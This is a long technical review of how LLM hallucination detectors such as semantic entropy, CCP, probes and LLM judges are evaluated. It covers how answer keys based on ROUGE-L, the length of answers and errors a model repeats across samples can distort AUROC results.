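Farquhar and colleagues tested the paragraph version of semantic entropy on FactualBio, a dataset of 21 biographies that GPT-4 wrote about people with Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The researchers labelled the biographies' 150 claims themselves and found 45 false.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The researchers also discarded the most suspect claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy did best until the researchers had discarded 20% of the claims, after which P(True) was slightly ahead.

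The sample is small, with 45 false and 105 true claims. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.80, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.08 by a standard approximation. The real margin is probably wider, because the approximation assumes that claims are independent, and claims from the same biography are not. The article also does not report agreement between human labellers, so the detector cannot be compared with a second human.

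Such tests may take more work with newer models. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim. Another model, Sonnet 5, compared all 100 claims with Wikipedia. People then checked the 20 claims it had marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those verdicts. That left five known errors among the 88 claims that the evidence could confirm or contradict, although nobody rechecked the claims that Sonnet 5 had passed.

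At that error rate, finding 45 false claims would mean labelling about 800, which would cost roughly $6,000 at the price Niwa and colleagues paid. The DeepSeek model chose which five facts to state about each person, so a full biography would probably contain more errors.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, tested Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), a detector that uses token probabilities. At each position in the text, an NLI model sorts the other tokens the language model might have written into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it, and CCP ignores the rest. If the text gives a birth year of 1941, "1942" counts as a contradiction, but a word that would have started a different claim is ignored. The score is high when contradicting alternatives hold much of the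 probability.

On biographies with human-labelled claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.64 for a Chinese model, 0.66 for an Arabic one and 0.68 for a Russian one. Perplexity scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on the same texts. For GPT-4 writing in Arabic, CCP's AUROC was 0.56 ± 0.05, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### HalluEntity: finding the wrong word

A claim can be wrong because of a single name or date. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for locating such errors from 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Annotators on an earlier project, FActScore, had marked short factual statements from each biography as supported by the person's Wikipedia page, unsupported or irrelevant. GPT-4o then transferred these labels to the words of the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result by hand.

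If a biography said someone was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia, and Wikipedia supported only the date, the date was labeled "true" and the town "false". Strictly, these labels measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

The dataset has 18,785 entities, of which 15% are labelled false. Yeh and colleagues tested five scores, including CCP and the plain likelihood and entropy of the tokens. SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare they are and passes suspicion on from earlier tokens to later ones. These are the results when Llama 3 8B computes the scores:

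| Score | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Precision and recall are measured at the threshold that best balances them, which the researchers found using the labels. A user without labels would generally do worse. At its best threshold, CCP flags everything. Focus flags about 26% of the entities, although only 15% are false, and still misses a third of the false ones.

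Even the AUROC of 0.78 should be discounted somewhat, because HalluEntity counts almost every piece of text as an entity, including "he", "is" and punctuation marks, and labels such filler as true. A score can therefore do well by ignoring filler, without distinguishing correct names from wrong ones. Focus ignores filler by design, and Yeh and colleagues found that it often flagged correct names and nationalities. All five scores did poorly on biographies where less than 10% of the entities were false.

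Using a larger or different model to compute the scores rarely helped. Across 17 models, Focus had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.79, and likelihood had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62. But none of these models had written the biographies. In Manakul and colleagues' test, GPT-3's own probabilities did much better than LLaMA's, so HalluEntity may underestimate how well these scores work on a model's own text. It also can't test semantic entropy, because that method doesn't score each word. Yeh and colleagues don't report how often the human labellers agreed with each other.

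### A large comparison without reference-free detectors

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six sets of metrics on the output of 37 models and concluded that metrics often fail to align with human judgments. None of the six sets is reference-free, which limits the result as evidence against automated detectors. Four sets measure, respectively, word overlap with a reference or source text, similarity of meaning, consistency as judged by a trained evaluator, and agreement between answers to generated questions. The fifth consists of classifiers, including a GPT-4o mini judge, and the sixth combines several metrics.

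The human labels also cover only four systems, all of which predate ChatGPT. They come from BEGIN, a dataset in which people judged whether conversational replies from GPT-2, T5 and two other systems were faithful to a supplied document. Nobody labelled the output of the 37 models that Kulkarni and colleagues used to study how the metrics responded to things like model size. In HaluEval, another of their datasets, ChatGPT was instructed to write false answers, so each label records whether the answer was written to be false.

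On the three parts of BEGIN, the GPT-4o mini judge had weighted F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. F1 combines precision and recall, and weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful replies by how common each is.

Two other metrics seemed to agree well with people on two parts of BEGIN. But when Kulkarni and colleagues looked at the individual verdicts, they found that both metrics had called every reply a hallucination, which was usually right because most of the replies were unfaithful. The study is a good reason to check individual verdicts as well as averages, but it doesn't show how well SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy agrees with people.

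### From biographies to medicine

Some writers already recommend detectors for expert work. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", citing Farquhar and colleagues' results on general questions and longer texts. The questions closest to medicine in that work were life-science questions from the BioASQ dataset, and GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers.

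This evidence only weakly supports using a detector as a safety gate. A clinician might reject an answer that matches the reference but leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy can't catch errors a model makes consistently, so it would miss an outdated dose that the model repeated in every sample.

A more convincing test would have clinicians label answers from the model a hospital planned to use. At least two would need to label the same answers, to give a kappa between clinicians for comparison. Three annotators independently labelled Niwa and colleagues' claims, which could be used for a similar test of detectors outside medicine.

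### Whether the best detector stays the best

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is safe to choose a detector because it did best in someone else's test, as a hospital that can't run its own might do. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, they ran 46 detectors on four datasets and three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2).

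Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Detector rankings for the same model on different datasets had an average tau of only 0.09 to 0.13. A detector that beats another on one dataset therefore has about a 55% chance of beating it on a different one.

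Rankings were more consistent between models on the same dataset. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.71 for long answers checked against Wikipedia and 0.66 for short factual answers, but only 0.34 for answers based on a supplied text and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist.

Only one of the four datasets, RAGTruth, has human labels. Its annotators marked every passage that contradicted the supplied text or had no support in it, and Agnimo and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any such passage. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters labelled the other three datasets. When the researchers relabelled them with a different model, the comparison between detectors hardly changed, so the choice of labelling model probably doesn't explain the instability. A likelier cause is that the datasets measure different things. RAGTruth measures whether answers are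 faithful to the supplied text, two others measure whether answers are correct or supported, and the fourth measures whether the model declines to answer when it should.

The results on RAGTruth's human labels were also weak. For the larger Llama 2 model, answer length predicted hallucinations better than any detector tested, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best detector, which uses the model's attention weights, scored 0.69, and P(True) scored 0.63. Longer answers have more chances to include at least one unsupported passage. Among the shortest fifth of answers, 27% had one, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

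Agnimo and colleagues therefore also compared answers of similar length, which left length with almost no predictive value. For Mistral, CCP and the probability of the whole answer still had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in every length group. For both Llama models, the same two scores were close to guessing or worse. A developer who had validated CCP on Mistral with human labels would not have learned that it performs this poorly on the Llama models.

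In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) report an even less stable ranking for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They tested four detectors on compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 200 trivia questions for each model. Semantic entropy ranked last for Llama, with an AUROC of 0.69, and first for Qwen, with 0.89. A simple measure of word overlap between samples ranked first for Llama and third for Qwen. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.67.

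Five of the six pairs among the four detectors switched order, but two random rankings of four items would disagree at least that much one time in six. The AUROCs are also very uncertain, because only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's were labeled correct. Semantic entropy's 95% interval for Llama runs from 0.50 to 0.86. The study therefore shows that its rankings are unreliable, but it is weak evidence that the true rankings reverse.

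These labels weren't human either. Software marked an answer correct if it matched the key exactly or shared enough words with it. Mittal and Mittal cite work by Janiak and colleagues to show that the labelling method can change how detectors rank. By this measure, Qwen answered 2.5% of the questions correctly. Llama-2-7B, a larger but older model, got 26% of trivia questions right in a test by Kossen and colleagues. Some of the gap may come from the questions, the models' size or the compression, but the software may also have marked correct answers as wrong.

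## How far do automatic answer keys distort the evidence about detectors?

Researchers who test detectors on short questions usually have software mark each answer right or wrong by comparing it with an answer key. The detector never sees the key, but its AUROC measures how well it predicts the software's verdicts, so any systematic mistake in those verdicts affects the AUROC.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules that well-known detector papers used for marking answers correct. Most used ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words an answer shares with the key. Chen and colleagues, who designed EigenScore, accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L was above 0.5, and separately tried a measure of similarity in meaning. Other researchers used a threshold of 0.3. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a sentence-length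 answer meant the same as the expected one.

### How ROUGE-L marks an answer

ROUGE-L was designed for grading summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the answer n words and the key m words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The answer key was "1813". The model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended with the right year. That answer scores 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination at a threshold of 0.3. With a one-word key, every answer of six words or more fails at 0.3, even if it contains the key. At 0.5, every answer of three words or more fails. But "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a key of "24 episodes" and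 passes at 0.3.

Janiak and colleagues asked two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as briefly as possible, but the models often gave longer answers. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, an LLM judge (GPT-4o mini with the answer key) marked 39% of Mistral's answers correct, while ROUGE-L marked 7.8% correct. ROUGE-L therefore marked wrong at least four of every five answers that the judge accepted. This may also explain Mittal and Mittal's figure of 2.5% for Qwen.

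### Checking the labels against people

To find out which labels were better, Janiak and colleagues had three volunteers grade 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The volunteers agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.799. Measured against their consensus, the two kinds of software did as follows at finding wrong answers:

| Source of labels | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
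| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Only one set of counts fits these rates. The volunteers found 70 answers wrong and 130 right. The judge and ROUGE-L each flagged 67 of the 70 wrong answers, but ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the 130 right answers, compared with 24 for the judge.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the sample's precision figures don't carry over to a whole benchmark. Across all the answers to three question sets, ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama, measured against the judge's verdicts. Overall, ROUGE-L separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected better than BERTScore or any of three other automatic measures.

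Janiak and colleagues used the human labels only to choose between ROUGE-L and the judge, and then scored the detectors against the judge. About a quarter of the answers that the judge flagged in the human study were right, so the judge's labels also contain errors.

### The same detectors under two sets of labels

The next table gives AUROCs on NQ-Open. For each model, the two columns use the same detector scores and differ only in the labels. eRank, which Janiak and colleagues adapted, estimates how many dimensions an answer's hidden states occupy. The last row uses the number of tokens in the answer as its suspicion score.

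| Score | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

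On Mistral's answers, eRank would have looked like a breakthrough with ROUGE-L labels, but it was mediocre with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues present it as an example of how bad labels can mislead people who design detectors. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge's labels also moved semantic entropy from fourth among the five detectors to first.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop, for perplexity on Mistral's answers. The AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584, and the 45.9% comes from dividing that fall by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. Neither percentage allows for the fact that guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters. Semantic entropy lost about a third of its lead.

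ROUGE-L labels don't inflate every detector's score. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama was 0.769 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.832 with the judge's. The gap between ROUGE-L and judge scores also shrank when the prompt included five examples of short answers, because the models wrote answers that looked more like the keys. With those examples, semantic entropy for Mistral averaged 0.750 across the three question sets with ROUGE-L labels and 0.732 with the judge's. Perplexity still fell from 0.777 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.635 with the judge's.

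The judge labels a refusal to answer as a hallucination, although a refusal contains no false claim. This matters most for Llama with the five examples, which refused 924 of 4,150 questions from SQuAD, the third question set. Part of a detector's AUROC there could come from recognising refusals.

### Answer length as a confounder

Under ROUGE-L, counting tokens beat every detector on both models, as the last row of the table shows. This is the most awkward result for detector research. Once an answer contains the key, each further word lowers its ROUGE-L score, so longer answers are more likely to be labelled wrong. This favors any detector whose score rises with length. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. For semantic entropy the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63, which may be why it depended less on the choice of labels.

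Length still helped identify wrong answers under the judge's labels. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 across the three question sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. For Llama, the spread of lengths among the samples had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models add text to wrong answers to keep them coherent, and that one error leads to others.

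They also tried to isolate the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no claims. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 with one repetition and 0.964 with four. It also rose on the other two question sets. The paper doesn't say which detector produced these numbers, though the starting values on two of the three sets match those for perplexity with ROUGE-L labels. Repeating a sentence doesn't change whether it is true, so the increase in AUROC can't reflect a better ability to find falsehoods.

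Even perfectly accurate labels can depend on an answer's length if a single error makes the whole answer count as wrong, as in Agnimo and colleagues' test. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance.

A label based on the share of errors avoids much of this distortion. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used long answers whose entities Obeso and colleagues' procedure had already checked by web search. They counted an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities were unsupported. Answer length alone then had an AUROC of only 0.59 for answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.52 for those by a 70-billion-parameter one. Researchers who report a detector's AUROC could easily report the figure for length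 beside it.

### Why shared errors inflate AUROC and random errors lower it

Wrong labels don't always make detectors look better, and the effect depends on which answers are mislabeled. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong and 100 right answers, and 70 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones are long. A crude detector gives every long answer the same high score and every short answer the same low one. If we pair each wrong answer with each right one, the wrong answer scores higher in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and ties in 42%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

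In the example, software now labels the answers. It catches every wrong one but also marks 20 right ones as wrong. In one version, those 20 are a random draw from the right answers, so 6 are long and 14 are short. In another, all 20 are long, as they might be under ROUGE-L.

| Labels | Marked wrong: long / short | Marked right: long / short | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 0.70 |
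| 20 random errors | 76 / 44 | 24 / 56 | 0.67 |
| 20 errors, all on long answers | 90 / 30 | 10 / 70 | 0.81 |

The detector's scores are the same throughout. The software's precision (83%) and recall (100%) are also the same in the last two rows. Yet the detector looks slightly worse than it is in one of those rows and much better than it is in the other. If the software had wrongly flagged 20 short answers instead, the AUROC would have fallen to 0.60.

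For random errors there is a general formula. Let A be the true AUROC, α the share of truly wrong answers among those marked wrong, and β their share among those marked right. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (α − β)(A − 0.5)

In the second row α is 100/120 and β is 0, which gives 0.5 + 0.83 × 0.20 = 0.67. Random errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough answers the ranking stays the same. Errors that depend on length, phrasing or hedging instead favour detectors that react to the same feature, and a bigger test set makes the false result look more certain.

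This is why a labeller's overall agreement with people isn't enough to validate it. Someone also has to check which answers it gets wrong.

### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge solves the wording problem, but the judge still needs a definition of hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues give two. Let R be the reference answer and c a claim in the model's answer. R ⊨ c means the reference supports the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means the reference contradicts it.

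- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if it contains some claim c for which R ⊨ c doesn't hold.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if it contains some claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is specific enough to check and is false.

One of their questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the key is "Melbourne". Different answers would fare as follows:

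| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Accepted | Accepted |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Accepted |
| Melbourne, founded in 1701 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The definitions disagree only about correct answers that add a true detail. This disagreement matters because chatbots add details constantly. Reference faithfulness is a sensible standard for a summary, which shouldn't go beyond its source. It is less suitable for trivia questions, because an answer key isn't meant to include every true fact about its subject.

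To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models answer the same 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the answer key and searching the web where the key didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.808.

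Seven LLM judges then graded the answers, each with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt told the judge to flag any claim that the key didn't support and to use no outside knowledge. The correctness prompt said that a detail missing from the key isn't a hallucination unless it is false. These are the results for Mistral's 300 answers, of which the person had accepted 147:

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | Right answers marked wrong, faithfulness → correctness |
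|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 0.619 | 144 → 40 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 0.626 | 117 → 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 0.601 | 72 → 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 28 → 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 0.496 | 60 → 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 0.428 | 89 → 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 0.218 | 65 → 2 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 right answers. It was probably following its instructions, since nearly all of Mistral's answers included information that wasn't in the key. If so, its kappa of 0.021 reflects how far the instructions were from factual correctness and is weak evidence of the judge's ability. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have read the same prompt more loosely, which happened to bring it closer to the human labels. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why the two models differ. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B made the opposite error and accepted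 117 of 153 wrong answers.

The correctness prompt was also longer and took the judge through a series of questions, so its structure might have explained the gain. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on one judge, GPT-5-mini, by writing a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the correctness prompt. Over all 900 answers, the faithfulness prompts had kappas of 0.41 (terse) and 0.31 (structured), and the correctness prompts had kappas of 0.71 (terse) and 0.74 (structured). For this judge, the gain came from the change in definition rather than the added structure.

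Another experiment tested whether the extra details caused the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both people had accepted and had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not change them. People checked the shortened answers and discarded two bad ones. The average answer shrank from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, had flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (53%) but flagged only 32 of the shortened ones (23%). Shortening cleared 45 answers but caused four others to be flagged. The extra details therefore explain more than half of the false alarms in this sample, but the remaining ones had other causes.

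Even with the thresholds that agreed best with the human labels, ROUGE-L's kappas were at most 0.48. Those thresholds lay between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in published work. A strict NLI model, which counted an answer as correct only if the key entailed all of it, did worst, with kappas of 0.05 or less.

Once they had the right definition, the judges GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had kappas between 0.79 and 0.81 with the main annotator on complete answers, close to the 0.83 between the two people. On the 258 answers that a length limit had cut off mid-sentence, the judges' kappas were between 0.53 and 0.58, while the kappa between the two people was 0.75. The judges also did worse on long answers that were complete. They disagreed with the annotator on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens.

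The judges' errors are also concentrated in long answers, where EigenScore and several other detectors give their highest scores. These errors could raise or lower the detectors' AUROC. GPT-5-mini with the correctness prompt wrongly flagged 56 answers, which would favor a detector that also scored them highly. It also missed 60 that it should have flagged, which would count against a detector that correctly suspected them. Valjakka and colleagues ran no detectors, so their study doesn't show which effect is larger.

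### Probes trained on a judge's labels

Bad labels distort only the testing of a sampling-based detector, but they distort both the training and the testing of a probe. If a judge tends to reject correct answers that hedge, the probe trains on hidden states from correct answers labelled "wrong", and it can lower its training error by learning to recognise hedging. If the same judge labels the test set, the probe scores higher for reproducing the judge's mistakes, and a fresh test set labelled the same way doesn't expose the problem.

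Fujikawa and Sato discuss this risk for their own detector. Their probe turns each token's hidden state into 256 features, keeps each feature's highest value across the answer, and combines those values into one score. It adds a median of 0.5% to answer generation time. On four sets of short questions and three models, its AUROCs ranged from 0.815 to 0.937. GPT-5 mini labeled the answers for both training and testing by comparing them with a key.

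Fujikawa and Sato couldn't feasibly label enough of the models' answers by hand, so they checked the judge on statements from TruthfulQA, which come with human labels. Its verdicts matched those labels 95.3% of the time. The judge accepted only 4 of 873 wrong answers but rejected 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

If a probe had learned only that habit and picked out exactly those 83 answers, its AUROC would be 0.54. Those answers make up 8.7% of the 952 that the judge marked wrong, and every other comparison would be a tie. If the judge is equally accurate on the models' own answers, its habits can't explain most of a score of 0.9.

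That condition is doubtful for two reasons. First, the 95.3% figure leaves out 147 of the original 2,000 statements. Fujikawa and Sato had the judge recheck every answer it rejected, this time relying on its own knowledge, and discarded the answer if the judge now accepted it. Depending on how people had labelled those 147, the judge's original verdicts agreed with people on between 88% and 96% of all 2,000 statements. Second, the same rule removed 18% to 25% of the answers to SQuAD questions, so the reported AUROCs leave out many answers on which the judge contradicted itself, though a detector in use would have to score them.

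The statements also came from the benchmark rather than from the models under test. The counts in the check give a kappa of 0.91. When Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade models' own answers to TruthfulQA questions, its kappa with the annotator was 0.48 to 0.66, even with the correctness prompt. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and Valjakka and colleagues discarded nothing. Still, the judge may be considerably less reliable on the wordy answers that detectors have to score than on a benchmark's clean statements.

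Fujikawa and Sato also evaluate their detectors with a second judge. A second judge can reveal a bias specific to GPT-5 mini, but not one that judges share, such as a bias against hedged answers. They leave a test against human annotations to future work. This test could be small, with people labeling a few hundred answers from the probe's test set, including many correct ones that hedge or elaborate. If the probe scored those correct answers higher than plain correct ones, it would have learned at least some of the judge's biases along with whatever it learned about truth.

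## When does agreement between samples indicate truth?

A sampling-based detector measures how much a model's answers agree, which can be misleading even if researchers test the detector against perfect labels. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked the open model Llama 3 8B what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50. It answered "orange" nine times out of nine, but the Broncos wore white. The researchers also asked it for one reason South Carolina gave for leaving the Union. Six of the nine answers named slavery, which matches the answer key, and three named states' rights. If we sort these answers into those two groups, their semantic entropy is 0.64 nats. The entropy for the Broncos question is 0, so the detector would rate the wrong answer, "orange", as more trustworthy than the correct answer about South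 Carolina.

Agreement between samples indicates truth only under three conditions. First, wrong answers must differ from each other, so a model that can't reliably produce the correct birth year must give a different year each time. Second, right answers must agree, which requires a question with one right answer and a detector that can match different wordings of it. Third, the samples must reflect the model's uncertainty, because another answer that the model gives some probability to helps only if it appears among the samples.

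### How often a consistent answer is wrong

Call an answer consistent if all the samples agree with it. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong, s the share of wrong answers that are consistent, and c the share of right answers that are consistent. Then a fraction e·s of all answers is wrong and consistent, and a fraction (1 − e)·c is right and consistent. Bayes' rule gives the share of consistent answers that are wrong:

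P(wrong | consistent) = e·s / (e·s + (1 − e)·c)

The same result is easier to read as odds:

odds of being wrong, given consistency = e/(1 − e) × s/c

The first factor is the odds before anyone looks at the samples, and the second is how much the samples change those odds. If s is 0, every consistent answer is right. If s equals c, consistent answers are wrong exactly as often as inconsistent ones, so consistency doesn't help identify which answers are right.

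An invented example shows what can happen when a model improves. Two models each answer 1,000 questions, and a detector flags every inconsistent answer.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and inconsistent (caught) | 240 | 40 |
| Wrong but consistent (missed) | 60 | 60 |
| Right but inconsistent (false alarms) | 70 | 45 |
| Right and consistent | 630 | 855 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
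| Precision | 77% | 47% |
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.675 |
| Share of consistent answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 6.6% |

The stronger model makes 200 fewer errors, all of the kind the detector catches. The detector still misses the same 60 errors, so its recall drops by half even though the stronger model is better for users. A consistent answer from the stronger model is slightly more likely to be right than one from the weaker model, but the detector contributes much less to that accuracy. Keeping only consistent answers cuts the weaker model's error rate from 30% to 8.7%, but the stronger model's only from 10% to 6.6%.

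Applying the 80% recall measured on the weaker model to the stronger one would also give a wrong estimate. If the 40 errors caught were 80% of the total, the stronger model would have made 50 errors, which is half the true number.

Real models can come close to the case where s equals c. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Its majority answer was wrong on 52% of all questions, so high agreement barely lowered the odds of error. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on only 62% of questions, but its answer to those was wrong 36% of the time,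 compared with 48% overall. By the formula, s/c was about 0.85 for the larger model and 0.61 for the smaller one.

Ding found the same pattern in a smaller test of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed with each other more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, but its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet. These error rates don't apply to open questions of fact, because GPQA is hard, a few of its answer keys may be wrong, and some of the agreement comes from a bias toward certain answer letters. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions.

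### Self-consistent errors

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model gives consistently, along with a test for it. The researchers took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A natural language inference (NLI) model then checked whether the answers entailed each other. A wrong first answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if even one differed. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded the answers against a key, and the researchers excluded refusals. They reviewed 300 of the grades by hand and disagreed with one.

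They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly, much as in the invented example. All nine models date from 2024, and the comparison was across sizes, not generations, so the trend may not hold for today's best systems.

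Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and question set, they built two tests with equal numbers of wrong answers, one where the errors were all self-consistent and one where they were all inconsistent. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
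|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained methods at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where it often did worse than guessing. This is because a self-consistent error has, by definition, the lowest possible score, so it ties with consistent right answers and scores below those that vary. In the invented example, 95% of the stronger model's right answers are consistent, so the AUROC on its 60 self-consistent errors alone would be half of 0.95, or 0.475.

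The 2024 semantic entropy paper warns that its method misses consistent mistakes. Its lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, repeated the warning when the paper came out, and added in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* that AI's most dangerous failures are those in which a system is confident and systematic.

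The other methods in the table don't compare samples, but they also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors. These errors are therefore harder to detect in general, and not just by definition for methods that compare samples. P(True) and the probes still mostly stayed above chance, so the model's probabilities and hidden states contained some sign of the error.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the difficulty of detecting repeated errors is circular, since agreement between samples defines these errors and the detector relies on disagreement. They drew three answers per question from each of four models and called an error repeated if at least two answers agreed. Detection by disagreement had an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 lower for repeated errors than for scattered ones. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 when they used two measures of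 variation that were not part of the definition. Those measures still compare samples, so some of the circularity probably remains.

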